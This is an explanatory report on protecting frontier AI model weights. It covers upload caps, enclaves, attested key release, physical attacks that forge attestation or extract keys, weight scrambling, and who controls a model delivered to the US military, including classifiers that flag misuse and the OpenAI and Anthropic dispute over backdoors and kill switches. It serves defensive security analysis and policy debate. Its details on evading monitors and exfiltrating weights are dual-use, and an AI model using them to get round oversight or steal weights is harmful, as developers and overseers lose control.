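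Upload limits protect the weights less well for the largest customers. If all three million people the US military wants to reach through GenAI.mil each received about 27 kilobytes of text a day from one model, the total would be about 80 gigabytes a day. A cap just high enough for that would let a terabyte of weights out in under two weeks. A public service with 100 million such users sends out 2.7 terabytes a day, which is more than the size of the weights, and pictures or video would add to that. A commenter on the forum copy of Greenblatt's post, *preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, thinks it "reasonably likely" that outflow and weights are of comparable size in normal commercial use, and considers that enough for the method to make sense. Thiergart and colleagues need the weights to be "substantially larger" than the outflow, which is easier to achieve for a model that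 stays inside the company.

A developer can also shrink the outputs. The drafters suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning and sending only the answer, or summarizing the results of many experiments before they leave the enclave. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers more briefly and then compressed the text, reducing it to about 3 per cent of its original size. A link of 30 kilobits per second could then carry the same answers as the 1-megabit link, and sending a terabyte of weights over it would take more than eight years. However, the user receives a shorter rewrite, which is fine for a summary but not for a document whose exact wording matters.

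Rinberg and colleagues also had a small model attempt each problem and then ask a larger model ten yes-or-no questions about the attempt. Only the answers, ten bits in all, had to cross the boundary. Of the problems that the small model had failed and the larger one could solve, the small model then solved 23 to 72 per cent on the easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on the harder ones. But it did nearly as well in a control experiment where it answered its own questions. On one set of school mathematics problems, it recovered 19 per cent alone and 23 per cent with help. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the small model reconsidering its attempt, so these results do not yet show that ten bits can replace access to a strong model.

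Anthropic already caps outgoing data to protect its weights, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). A companion rule in the same paper allows a message to leave the inference server only in response to an incoming request, which prevents planted software from starting a transfer on its own.

The cap on the network link does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, so the draft combines it with interlocking doors, escorts and dual authorization. For the same reason, the draft's rule on physical media matters as much as the cap.

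### The cost to research

Security of this kind slows people down. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, sets out this objection in his 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He argues that restricting access to the weights leaves fewer employees able to contribute, and that compartmentalizing knowledge leaves fewer people looking at each problem. He thought no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so one that halved its speed, or annoyed its researchers into leaving, would lose its place. He also ruled out government clearances for everyone, because the leading American companies depend on many noncitizens.

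Brundage thinks complete protection is unnecessary and that companies should concentrate on the weights of a few models. Research ideas are too hard to contain, since an employee can pass one on in a sentence or two. Weights are large, and almost nobody needs to handle them directly, even among a company's own researchers. He compares them to the master keys behind internet encryption, which billions of people rely on but hardly anyone can access.

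His position supports the enclave but counts against some of the measures around it. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect research, software, and the models' inputs and outputs as well as the weights. They can reply that the strictest rules apply only inside the enclave, that the outer network leaves room for quick experiments, and that most of the inconvenience begins only after a company activates the level. Others could share the expense. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to develop the hardware, software and buildings so that they are available if the country needs them. Brundage also wants governments to help pay for research that no single company has enough reason to fund.

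The reply is convincing for people who only need to ask the model questions. It is weaker for those who train models or study their internals, because their daily work happens inside the enclave. The draft's rules on rooms could also burden far more people than seems intended. Every access point to the outer network must be in a Red Zone, and only SenL-5 custodians may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Read literally, these rules would require a SenL-4 researcher to have a custodian beside her all day even to use the looser outer network. The company would have to make hundreds of people custodians or hire a great many escorts, and either would conflict with the aim of keeping the number of custodians small.

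Nobody has published a measurement of how much an SL5 laboratory would slow down. According to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, the team is building mock SL5 data centres as prototypes in coordination with leading AI companies, and these may provide some evidence.

### What developers have promised

A company can help with a prototype without committing to use the result. Developers make their public commitments mainly in the safety frameworks they began publishing after a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent.

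The assessment covers protection against theft under risk treatment, where the median score was 21 per cent. Risk treatment also includes safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe, so the figure does not measure weight security alone. The frameworks' wording is a better guide to what a customer can rely on. Stelling and colleagues found many phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", as well as promises to develop protections later. Some companies had weakened earlier commitments without clearly explaining why. A company may protect its weights better or worse than its framework promises, and a customer cannot tell which from the documents alone.

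On hostile states, Brundage wrote that some companies admitted they could not yet stop sophisticated attackers but were working towards doing so, while others were not trying to. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise judges that current best practice falls short of SL5.

The law adds some pressure. California requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally, and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. It is still unclear what counts as a violation, and companies have a reason to promise little because vague commitments are hard to violate. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models can show they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria.

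### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues list many questions that they have not settled.

| Area | Open questions |
|---|---|
| Staff | Is private vetting enough without government help? How should a company screen non-US citizens and staff abroad? Do privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois allow the monitoring? |
| Networks | Can any number of encryption devices protect a long-distance link from a hostile state? How low should the cap be? How does a site keep working when an encryption device fails and blocks the link? |
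| Incoming data | Can screening find material that an attacker designed to corrupt a model? How should anyone test the screening, or extend it to new kinds of data? |
| Buildings | Does an enclave need its own rack, room or building? How much shielding is enough? Can sites share power and cooling? Is it enough for a company to certify its own rooms? |
| Machines | Will suitable chips arrive in time? Can they control everything that runs on them? Does the encryption need the NSA's own certification? |

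Isolation offers limited protection for a model's integrity because data still has to come in from outside. Under the draft, all incoming data waits in a separate staging area until it passes automatic screening, and people review what the screening flags. The draft describes the best available methods as inadequate against a sophisticated attacker. A cap on outgoing data would not help, because harmful training documents are incoming and a few of them take up very little space.

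The questions about staff and certification matter even more once a second organization is involved. The network described in the draft standard is for development, training and internal use, and the public cannot reach anything on it. The standard has requirements for suppliers and their subcontractors, but none for a customer who receives a copy of the weights.

The standard's closest rule covers encrypted physical media. A delivery like the one to Los Alamos would fit that rule fairly well until the drive reached the laboratory. Two people, including a custodian, would approve the copy, and a courier would carry the encrypted drive. But the rule is for transfers between enclaves that follow the same standard. It doesn't specify who holds the key at the other end, who may copy the file again, or who destroys the drive.

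The draft also uses a company's SenL-5 status in place of a government clearance and has the company's security chief, rather than a government official, certify the rooms. It has no provision for translating these back, so a cleared administrator at a weapons laboratory has no defined status under the standard. A planned comparison with the military's IL6 requirements may help with this in a later version.

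For now, a developer that adopts the draft and also sells to a classified site has two options. It can insist that the customer's site become an enclave. The site may already have the right walls, doors and guards, but it would probably need to add the cap, the signed-software rule and the shielded racks, and let the developer check them. Or the developer can treat the customer's copy as outside the standard, which is easy because each company decides which of its models to protect. The weights would then have the strictest defences at the developer's site but only whatever defences the customer has at the classified one. A customer that also wants each new model within 30 days could meet the enclave requirement in time only if it had built the enclave beforehand.

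## The case for hardware that protects the weights on any machine

A developer could avoid this choice if the customer's own machines kept the weights unreadable. The site's administrators could run the model, restart it and repair the equipment around it, but they could not copy the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes developers running their models "on hardware they do not own while retaining control over proprietary weights".

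Confidential computing, the existing technology for this, runs the model in a trusted execution environment. This is an area that the processor closes off from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and whoever administers it, so administrators cannot read the weights in memory. Intel, AMD, Nvidia and Amazon all sell versions. Customers can also encrypt their prompts so that only the protected area can read them. A government could then use a cloud provider's machines without the provider's staff seeing its questions.

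### How attested key release works

The developer also needs to know that the distant machine is genuine and that its software will not simply write the weights to a disk. Attested key release deals with this by separating the file from its key. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them by any route, but leaves the key with a key service, a program that releases it only on proof. The exchange then has five steps:

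1. As the machine starts, the chip computes a hash of each piece of software that it loads into the protected area.
2. The protected area creates a fresh pair of keys and keeps the private one. The chip then signs a report containing the hashes, the public key and a random number that the key service has just sent.
3. The key service checks the report. The manufacturer's certificate shows that a genuine chip signed it, and the random number shows that it is not a recording of an old one. The service also compares the hashes with a list of software that the developer has approved, and rejects versions with known flaws.
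4. If everything matches, the service encrypts the weight key with the public key from the report and sends it. Only the protected area can decrypt it.
5. The serving stack decrypts the weights inside the protected area and starts answering requests.

If an administrator adds a line of code to the serving stack that copies the weights to a drive, the program's hash changes. The key service then withholds the decryption key, so she has only the encrypted file. But a matching hash shows only which software is running. If the approved software has a flaw that lets a user read its memory, the check succeeds and the weights are still exposed. The check also doesn't show that the weights are the ones the developer tested, which requires a separate signature on the model file.

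The protection also has to cover every chip that holds part of the model. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, note that a single machine without the feature breaks the protection. The largest protected group they name is Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators. At 100 gigabytes or more per accelerator, one rack can hold several copies of the trillion-weight model at 8 bits, but the protection does not cover links between racks. Citing earlier measurements, they put the added delay from confidential computing at roughly 10 to 20 per cent, and say most inference still runs without it.

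### Key release on a closed network

The key service usually runs at the developer or the cloud provider, where a machine behind an air gap cannot reach it. The service therefore has to move inside the closed network, along with the data it would otherwise look up: the manufacturer's certificates, the list of chips and firmware versions that the manufacturer no longer trusts, and the developer's list of approved software. These lists are updated only with each delivery, so if a manufacturer withdraws a faulty firmware version the day after a delivery, the closed site will keep accepting that version until the next delivery.

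Moving the service also means deciding who holds the keys. There are at least four possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can release the weight key | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The customer runs the key service | The customer's security officers | They can approve software that copies the weights |
| The developer installs a sealed device that follows preset rules | Nobody at the site, outside those rules | The device has to resist the people who have custody of it, and new software needs new rules |
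| Each side holds half of the key | Both sides together | The developer needs a cleared employee at hand whenever the machines restart |
| The developer encrypts the key in advance for particular chips | Nobody, since only those chips can decrypt it | A replacement chip cannot run the model until the developer sends another key |

A government would probably find the first arrangement easiest to accept. It still protects the weights from a thief who takes the drives, and it can protect them from a dishonest administrator who cannot change the list of approved software. But it does not protect them from the customer as an institution, because the customer can change the list. The other three limit the customer's power over the key, but they make the system harder to run. After a power cut, for example, staff at a military site will want their model back within minutes, even if the developer's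 employee is unavailable.

All four also depend on the chip manufacturer, because the proof is only as trustworthy as the keys the manufacturer certifies. Gekker and colleagues say that in today's systems the hardware vendor manages the keys by default, and that who generates, holds and replaces them has "significant policy implications".

### How experts rank the idea

Their agenda also offers some evidence of how much support this approach has among specialists. RAND led the work with Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI developers. The researchers interviewed five senior specialists and drew up about 60 possible projects. They then held a workshop with 14 people, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society, who added ideas and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated the effort involved. Of 68 projects, confidential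 computing came fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for the weights came eighth. (The module was ninth until the researchers merged two overlapping projects on sharing information.)

Small changes in the scores could have changed this ranking a lot. Before averaging, the researchers converted each 5 to 100, each 4 to 10 and each 3 to 1. Confidential computing averaged 42.73, the average eleven raters would produce if four gave it a 5 and seven gave it a 4. If one of those four had given it a 4 instead, it would have averaged 34.5 and come ninth. The raters' original scores for confidential computing varied less than those for almost any other project, so they did agree that it matters.

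Both ideas scored low on cost-effectiveness, with confidential computing at 0.02 and the module at 0.03. The highest-scoring idea, a public library of security guidance, got 2.29. The researchers divided importance by the effort required and by the number of existing projects plus one, so confidential computing scored lower partly because Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic are already working on it.

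The authors disclose that three of them work for Irregular, which sells the kind of security testing and auditing that the agenda recommends, and that two of the three are co-founders with equity. Irregular also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded a start-up that makes monitoring tools for AI agents. RAND had independent reviewers look for signs that these interests had shaped the method or the recommendations. The disclosed interests have little to do with chips, but Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, wrote a 2025 white paper with Anthropic on confidential inference. The researchers found their experts largely through professional networks, so the ranking shows what people close to AI security want built. It doesn't establish whether the hardware can keep a capable attacker out, which is an engineering question.

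### What current chips lack

On that question, Thiergart and colleagues set a demanding test. Their SL5 draft lists what an AI accelerator needs before it may hold protected weights in an enclave. An accelerator plugs into an ordinary computer, called the host, which has its own processor. The draft treats that host as a possible enemy. The accelerator must therefore:

- carry an identity that the manufacturer built into it, and store its keys where the host cannot read them
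- control access to its own memory, cutting off the host before it decrypts incoming data and encrypting its results before it lets the host back in
- encrypt everything it sends to other accelerators
- accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and run only signed code
- resist physical tampering around the cores and memory, where the data is unencrypted.

Thiergart and colleagues describe several gaps in current products. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on the host processor's protected area to isolate memory and check code, so an attacker who breaks the host's protection can weaken the accelerator's too. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against.

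Another gap concerns what the draft calls composition attacks, in which an attacker combines operations that are each permitted. A program may have good reasons to copy a block of memory and to send a block to the host, but doing one after the other could send out the weights. One possible answer is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that leaves the host processor out of the trusted part of the system and has firmware check the order of operations. Another is to combine many small operations into larger ones that have been verified not to leak the weights. A developer can do this without the chip maker's help, but it makes the software more complicated.

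Jain and colleagues add that accelerator memory holds the weights unencrypted even when confidential computing is on. The hardware controls who may read the memory, but anyone who bypasses that control can read the weights. Encrypting the weights in memory would slow every step of the calculation, because the chip reads them constantly.

Developers cannot close most of these gaps by themselves. Thiergart and colleagues warn that customers have to press for hardware security features while the manufacturer is still designing the chip.

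### Cheap attacks on expensive machines

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks showing that the exclusion of physical attacks matters in practice. Each uses a small device, placed between a server's memory and its motherboard, to defeat the processor's protection.

| Attack | Machines affected | Reported equipment cost | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | $50 | Access to protected memory |
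| WireTap | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | A key that signs attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD servers with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Cryptographic keys, including some that sign attestation reports |

The Hacker News (2025) quotes Battering RAM's inventors as saying that their device passes every trust check at startup and turns malicious only later. A machine altered before delivery could therefore pass its first inspection.

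The WireTap researchers tested their stolen signing key on a system that works much like attested key release. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, they obtained the key in under 45 minutes and used it to send a forged report to a blockchain's test network, which accepted the report and sent back its secret seed. A key service for model weights would face the same problem, because a report signed with a genuine key looks valid wherever it comes from.

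TEE.fail, by researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, is more directly relevant to AI. Nvidia's protection for accelerators depends on the security of the host processor's protected area. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that breaking the host's protection also let them break the accelerator's attestation. A developer could then release the key to the weights to a machine that appears protected but isn't.

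Much of the weakness comes from how current processors encrypt memory. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted result, so someone watching the memory can learn from repetitions. An older Intel design for consumer chips varied the encryption with every write and resisted such attacks. Giving servers that property again requires changing the processor itself.

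The manufacturers regard these attacks as outside what they promised. Intel's security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), states that the research does not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same view of Battering RAM. SecurityWeek reports that Intel also pointed to a memory encryption feature in some of its processors and urged customers to guard their machines, while the researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update could fix the flaw. SC Media reports that neither company plans a remedy for TEE.fail. Their position is consistent with past practice, since confidential computing has always left physical attacks out of its threat models, according to *Security Highlight* (2025), a post from the test equipment maker Keysight.

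Some attacks do not need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only way to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, released in 2021. This secret and the firmware version determine the keys that sign attestation reports, so somebody who has the secret could make an outdated machine appear fully updated. The result covers one older generation of chips, but it means a guarded room does not protect every machine inside it.

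### Why custody matters more at the customer's site

*TEE Anchor* points out that an attacker has to install a device on the machine, so these attacks are harder to carry out in a cloud provider's tightly guarded data centre. The manufacturers' advice to guard the hardware is reasonable there, because the provider has guards and would put its whole business at risk if its technicians stole from customers.

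When the customer owns the machines, the hardware is supposed to protect the weights from the same people who guard the machines. Schneier (2025) notes in a post, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, that the TEE.fail attack requires control of the operating system's kernel as well as physical access. Getting kernel control would be a serious obstacle for a burglar, but a site administrator may already have it as part of her job. A colleague who replaces faulty memory has the physical access, so two ordinary employees could together meet both conditions.

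A stranger carrying a $50 device is unlikely to get into a classified site such as a nuclear weapons laboratory, which bans phones and posts armed guards. The site's closed network also prevents one version of the attack. If a key service is on the internet, a thief can buy his own server, extract its signing key at home and send the service a forged report without going near the developer or the customer. He cannot reach a key service behind an air gap, and the site can configure that service to accept only chips in its own inventory. WireTap similarly recommends that networks require permission before a machine can become trusted.

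The remaining danger comes from insiders, repair work and equipment altered in transit. The customer can reduce it by inspecting machines on arrival, sealing the cases, having two people present whenever anyone opens one, and recording every replaced part. But a developer without access to the building has to take the customer's word that this happens. For weights on a customer's premises, current confidential computing is therefore best understood as protection against outsiders and administrators who cannot open the machines.

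### Scrambling or locking the weights

CloakLM, built by Jain and colleagues, is meant to protect accelerator memory with software that developers could install today. Serving software normally stores a model's weights in long, orderly blocks, so somebody who copies the raw memory can work out which numbers belong to which layer. CloakLM loads the layers in random order, scatters the pieces across physical memory, and can move them again while the model runs. The authorized software keeps a map of the pieces, so it can still access them as if they were in their usual places. CloakLM also fills idle capacity on the link between host and accelerator with meaningless traffic, which leaves less bandwidth for a thief to copy the weights.

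Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on Nvidia L40S accelerators with models of 8 to 30 billion weights. They assumed that the attacker knew the model's design and had a correct answer to check guesses against. In about eight hours, they rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of an unprotected model from a copy of the memory, but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes when CloakLM was in use. They also tested eavesdropping on the link, but simulated the listening device in software and targeted a small image classifier. Scrambling reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90 per cent to 50 per cent, no better than chance.

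CloakLM did not measurably slow the models' answers as long as it moved the weights only occasionally. It added just 9 seconds or so to the loading time of the smallest model and about 36 seconds to that of the largest.

The meaningless traffic protects the weights much less than the scrambling does. It raised the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to just over 8 minutes, and at that rate a terabyte would still take only about three hours. The tests of the scrambling also covered only eight hours of fairly simple searching. Jain and colleagues want theft to cost as much as training an equivalent model. The tests do not show that CloakLM achieves this, because a state could keep the copied memory for years and develop better methods.

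CloakLM also assumes that the host computer, its operating system and its drivers are trustworthy. That assumption suits a developer that rents machines in someone else's data centre and fears the other tenants. CloakLM protects least when a developer hands a model to a classified site, because the customer's administrators run the host and can read the map and put the pieces back in order.

Another approach is to lock the model itself. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, remove a small set of the most influential weights and treat them as the key. Without the key, one of their models was right 1.02 per cent of the time on a test with 100 categories, where guessing gives 1 per cent. They also confine later training to the key, so an update can be sent as a small file. That would help a closed network that takes frequent deliveries. However, they tested small, older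 vision and language models, and a supplier's next major model is usually a new set of weights. The method also relies on trusted hardware to guard the key, and the complete model still has to be in memory while it runs.

### A sealed module for the weights

Confidential computing protects an area inside a general-purpose machine and, according to Gekker and colleagues, relies on dozens of components, any of which can expose the weights if it fails. The secure weight module, which experts ranked eighth, is meant to remove most of these dependencies. It would be a separate device that takes in prompts, stores the weights and does all the calculation inside a tamper-resistant case, and sends out answers. It would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions that an attacker could turn into a copying program.

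Inside the device, the weights would be stored separately, with no path to the area that handles prompts and answers. A separate monitor would check that the chip performs only valid operations, and the device would erase its secrets if it detected tampering. Because the design is much simpler than an ordinary accelerator, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that some of its protections hold.

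Banks and certificate authorities already use sealed devices, called hardware security modules, to guard cryptographic keys. These do small calculations with short keys, whereas a module for model weights would need roughly the computing power of a full accelerator. Existing tamper-resistance standards were also not written to address attacks by the strongest states. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates that developing resistance to such attacks would take 18 months to 4 years.

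Gekker and colleagues call the module "a proposed hardware device" and present its main parts, including the interface and the inference chip, as projects that still need people to take them on. They expect the complete module to be several years from production, so a military that wants each new model within 30 days will make many deliveries before it can buy the module. The design could also conflict with that pace, because they describe the weight store as "write-once". If that means the hardware can never accept a second set of weights, every new model would need a new device.

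Even a perfect module would leave one way to copy a model. In distillation, a user can collect the model's answers and train another model to imitate them. Gekker and colleagues suggest returning less detail with each answer, adding small amounts of noise and watching for suspicious patterns of questions. On a closed network, the customer would have to monitor the questions.

Someone would still have to decide which weights the module loads, who may update its firmware and who holds the keys. Gekker and colleagues think that leaving these powers with the hardware vendor may not suit such a device, but they do not say whether the developer or the customer should have them instead.

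## Should the supplier or the customer control a model after transfer?

Control of a transferred model has five parts: holding the key to the weights, seeing how people use the model, limiting what it may do, changing its behaviour and stopping it. One view is that the supplier must keep running its safety stack and keep its own staff involved, because otherwise nobody with the right expertise will notice a malfunction and nobody outside the customer's chain of command will notice misuse. The opposing view is that a military cannot depend on a system that its supplier can restrict or change, however good the supplier's reasons.

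On 27 February 2026, the US Defense Department acted on both views. It reached an agreement with OpenAI that leaves the company in charge of its own safety stack. That afternoon, Hegseth announced that he was excluding Anthropic, and his officials justified this partly by the risk that Anthropic would interfere with its model. But judging by the public evidence, OpenAI's agreement gives it more technical control over a model on classified systems than Anthropic ever had.

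### What OpenAI kept

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main clauses and describes the rest. The company has three red lines: its technology may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It relies on four protections:

- The model runs only in the cloud. OpenAI doesn't put it on edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as one on board a drone.
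- OpenAI has "full discretion" over its safety stack, and runs and updates the classifiers that check for breaches of the red lines.
- OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop".
- The contract restricts some uses.

A classifier is usually a smaller model that scores text for signs of a particular kind of misuse. Suppose an analyst asks the main model to turn purchased phone-location records into a timeline of one American's movements, and the classifier gives the request a high score. The safety stack could then refuse the request, or answer it and record a flag. If analysts learned to reword such requests, OpenAI could install a better classifier without changing the main model. A written usage policy would have no effect in this case unless a colleague reported the analyst.

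The contract is weaker than the red lines. It allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control, the clause prohibits nothing. OpenAI relies on cloud-only hosting to prevent this use, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on an edge device. This is a good argument for a weapon that must keep working when the enemy jams its radio. But a weapon with a working data link could receive decisions from a model in a distant data centre, so cloud-only hosting makes this use harder without ruling it out.

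OpenAI also says that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today, so the government cannot loosen the limits by changing the rules. But the clauses it quotes specify a dated version only for the directive on autonomous weapons, so lawyers could argue over whether the other references include later changes to the law.

On 2 March the two sides added firmer wording that prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with data bought from commercial brokers. That prohibition would cover the analyst's timeline. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, cannot use the service without a new agreement.

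### Who reads a flag, and what OpenAI can do about it

OpenAI does not explain who would see the flag on the analyst's request. The text that triggered it is classified, so most of OpenAI's staff are not allowed to read it. A cleared researcher could read it only if the department gave her access to that particular work, because a clearance does not entitle anyone to read everything at its level. If she concluded that the analyst was tracking an American, she could presumably tell the department's lawyers, but she might not be allowed to tell OpenAI's chief executive, since even a description of the request could be classified. OpenAI's leaders might then have to decide, without seeing the evidence, whether the department had broken the contract.

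OpenAI also does not specify whether the classifiers can block a request or only record it, whether an officer can override a block in an emergency, or how long the department would take to approve a new classifier. Having researchers "in the loop" could mean that they read flagged requests every day or attend a monthly meeting.

If the department breaks the terms, the only remedy OpenAI mentions is ending the contract. Because it controls the safety stack, OpenAI could take the milder step of tightening a classifier to block the forbidden use, but it does not say that it may do this as a penalty. Termination would take the model away from every user, including the many who followed the rules, perhaps in the middle of a war. Termination might also depend on whoever operates the cloud machines. A supplier may not be free to leave, either. Three days before the agreement, Hegseth warned Anthropic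 that he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to make the company supply Claude without restrictions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dismissed the reported safety layer as "safety theater" in a memo to staff that later leaked. He was not a neutral judge, because Anthropic had just lost the same customer to OpenAI. But outsiders cannot show that he was wrong while it is unclear who reads the flags and what happens when one is raised.

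OpenAI has not made these protections a condition of all its classified work. At Los Alamos, it handed over the weights of o3 and sees only what the scientists choose to report. Hegseth's January memo largely settles one term for the department's other suppliers by requiring "any lawful use" wording in every department contract for AI services. That wording covers what the customer may do but not who runs the classifiers or reads the logs, so a supplier could accept it and keep a full safety stack, as OpenAI says it has, or keep no safeguards. OpenAI says it asked the department to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company.

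### What Anthropic could see

The best public description of a supplier's position on classified networks comes from Anthropic's lawsuit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic supplied Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users that the department had run through Anthropic's partners since March 2025. Summary judgment decides a case without a trial when nobody disputes the facts that matter. The technical account comes largely from Anthropic executives, and the government offered no evidence against it. That makes the account reliable enough to decide a lawsuit, but no independent engineer has publicly confirmed it.

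Anthropic protects its commercial model by training Claude to behave as intended, running safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity, and making users accept a usage policy. The safeguards on Claude Gov were much reduced. A monitor gave prompts a risk score but could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce the policy by technical means or directly see whether the department followed it.

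This partly supports OpenAI's complaint that other developers had relied mainly on usage policies in national security work. Anthropic still had some influence through training, but that training took place before delivery. If an analyst had asked Claude Gov for the timeline, the model might have refused. If it had complied, the monitor might have recorded a high score, but only the government or its contractors could have acted on the score.

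### The department's case

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides were discussing Claude for GenAI.mil. The department wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

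On 24 February, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and told all military contractors to stop doing any business with it. The government later conceded that he had no statutory basis for the order to contractors.

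Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the department had crossed one of its red lines. He added that the model might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. He described Claude as "a black box controlled by a hostile party" and said it might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

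He also accused Anthropic of wanting an approval role in operational decisions. In court he based this on a meeting on 4 December, at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. If this is accurate, it's a strong point for the department, because a commander with minutes to decide cannot wait to reach an executive, even one who would agree. The court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any say beyond its usage policy. The call would have concerned only the two forbidden uses, but one of these was autonomous warfare, where commanders may have the least time.

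Michael's other example is weaker. In a conversation with a software vendor, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Michael identified no attempt to stop it, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object.

### No kill switch

Anthropic responded to the department's fears in a 96-page filing in April. It told the appeals court in Washington that it cannot manipulate Claude once the model is on classified military networks, the Associated Press reported in Newsday. According to Axios' *Anthropic*, the company also denied having any visibility, technical control or "kill switch" after deployment.

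According to the evidence in California, a deployed model does not drift, because its weights stay fixed. Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down the model, or read the department's prompts. It also can't patch the model as a software company patches a program, so it has to train a new one. The department and outside cloud providers test the new model with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with a baseline and with human responses. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise the tests. The department then decides whether to replace the old model.

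The government then changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, left this out and discussed only the risk from new versions. In a later filing, the government said that real-time access after deployment "is not DoW's true concern". *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the government made the same change in the Washington case. This is credible given the California filings, which the judge quoted directly.

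The government's remaining fear was that Anthropic would secretly build its own moral and political judgements into a future version of Claude. The absence of a kill switch does not rule this out, because a backdoor could be in the file on delivery and work without anyone at Anthropic accessing the machine. However, any developer could plant a backdoor, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. Its argument for singling out Anthropic therefore rested on distrust of the company.

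### Two statutes, two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts (Anthropic, 2026). In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit refused to block them. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the appeal judges as weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of the military's AI supply during a war. Both courts have since ruled in full.

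| | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 (2–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
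| Does it take hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes |
| Did the government punish protected speech? | Yes | No |
| Did it owe Anthropic a hearing first? | Yes | No |

Judge Lin read § 3252 as a law against covert acts such as hidden malicious code, whereas Anthropic had argued openly for contract terms. She wrote that many defence suppliers could slip an unwanted function into an update, and that Anthropic differed from them only in asking questions and publicly explaining its refusal. She saw no basis for expecting sabotage.

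She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He had not shown that he considered milder measures, and Michael had drafted the risk assessment, although the department's regulations assign it to the under secretary for intelligence. The draft came one working day after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government was retaliating against the company for its criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and left the department free to choose other suppliers.

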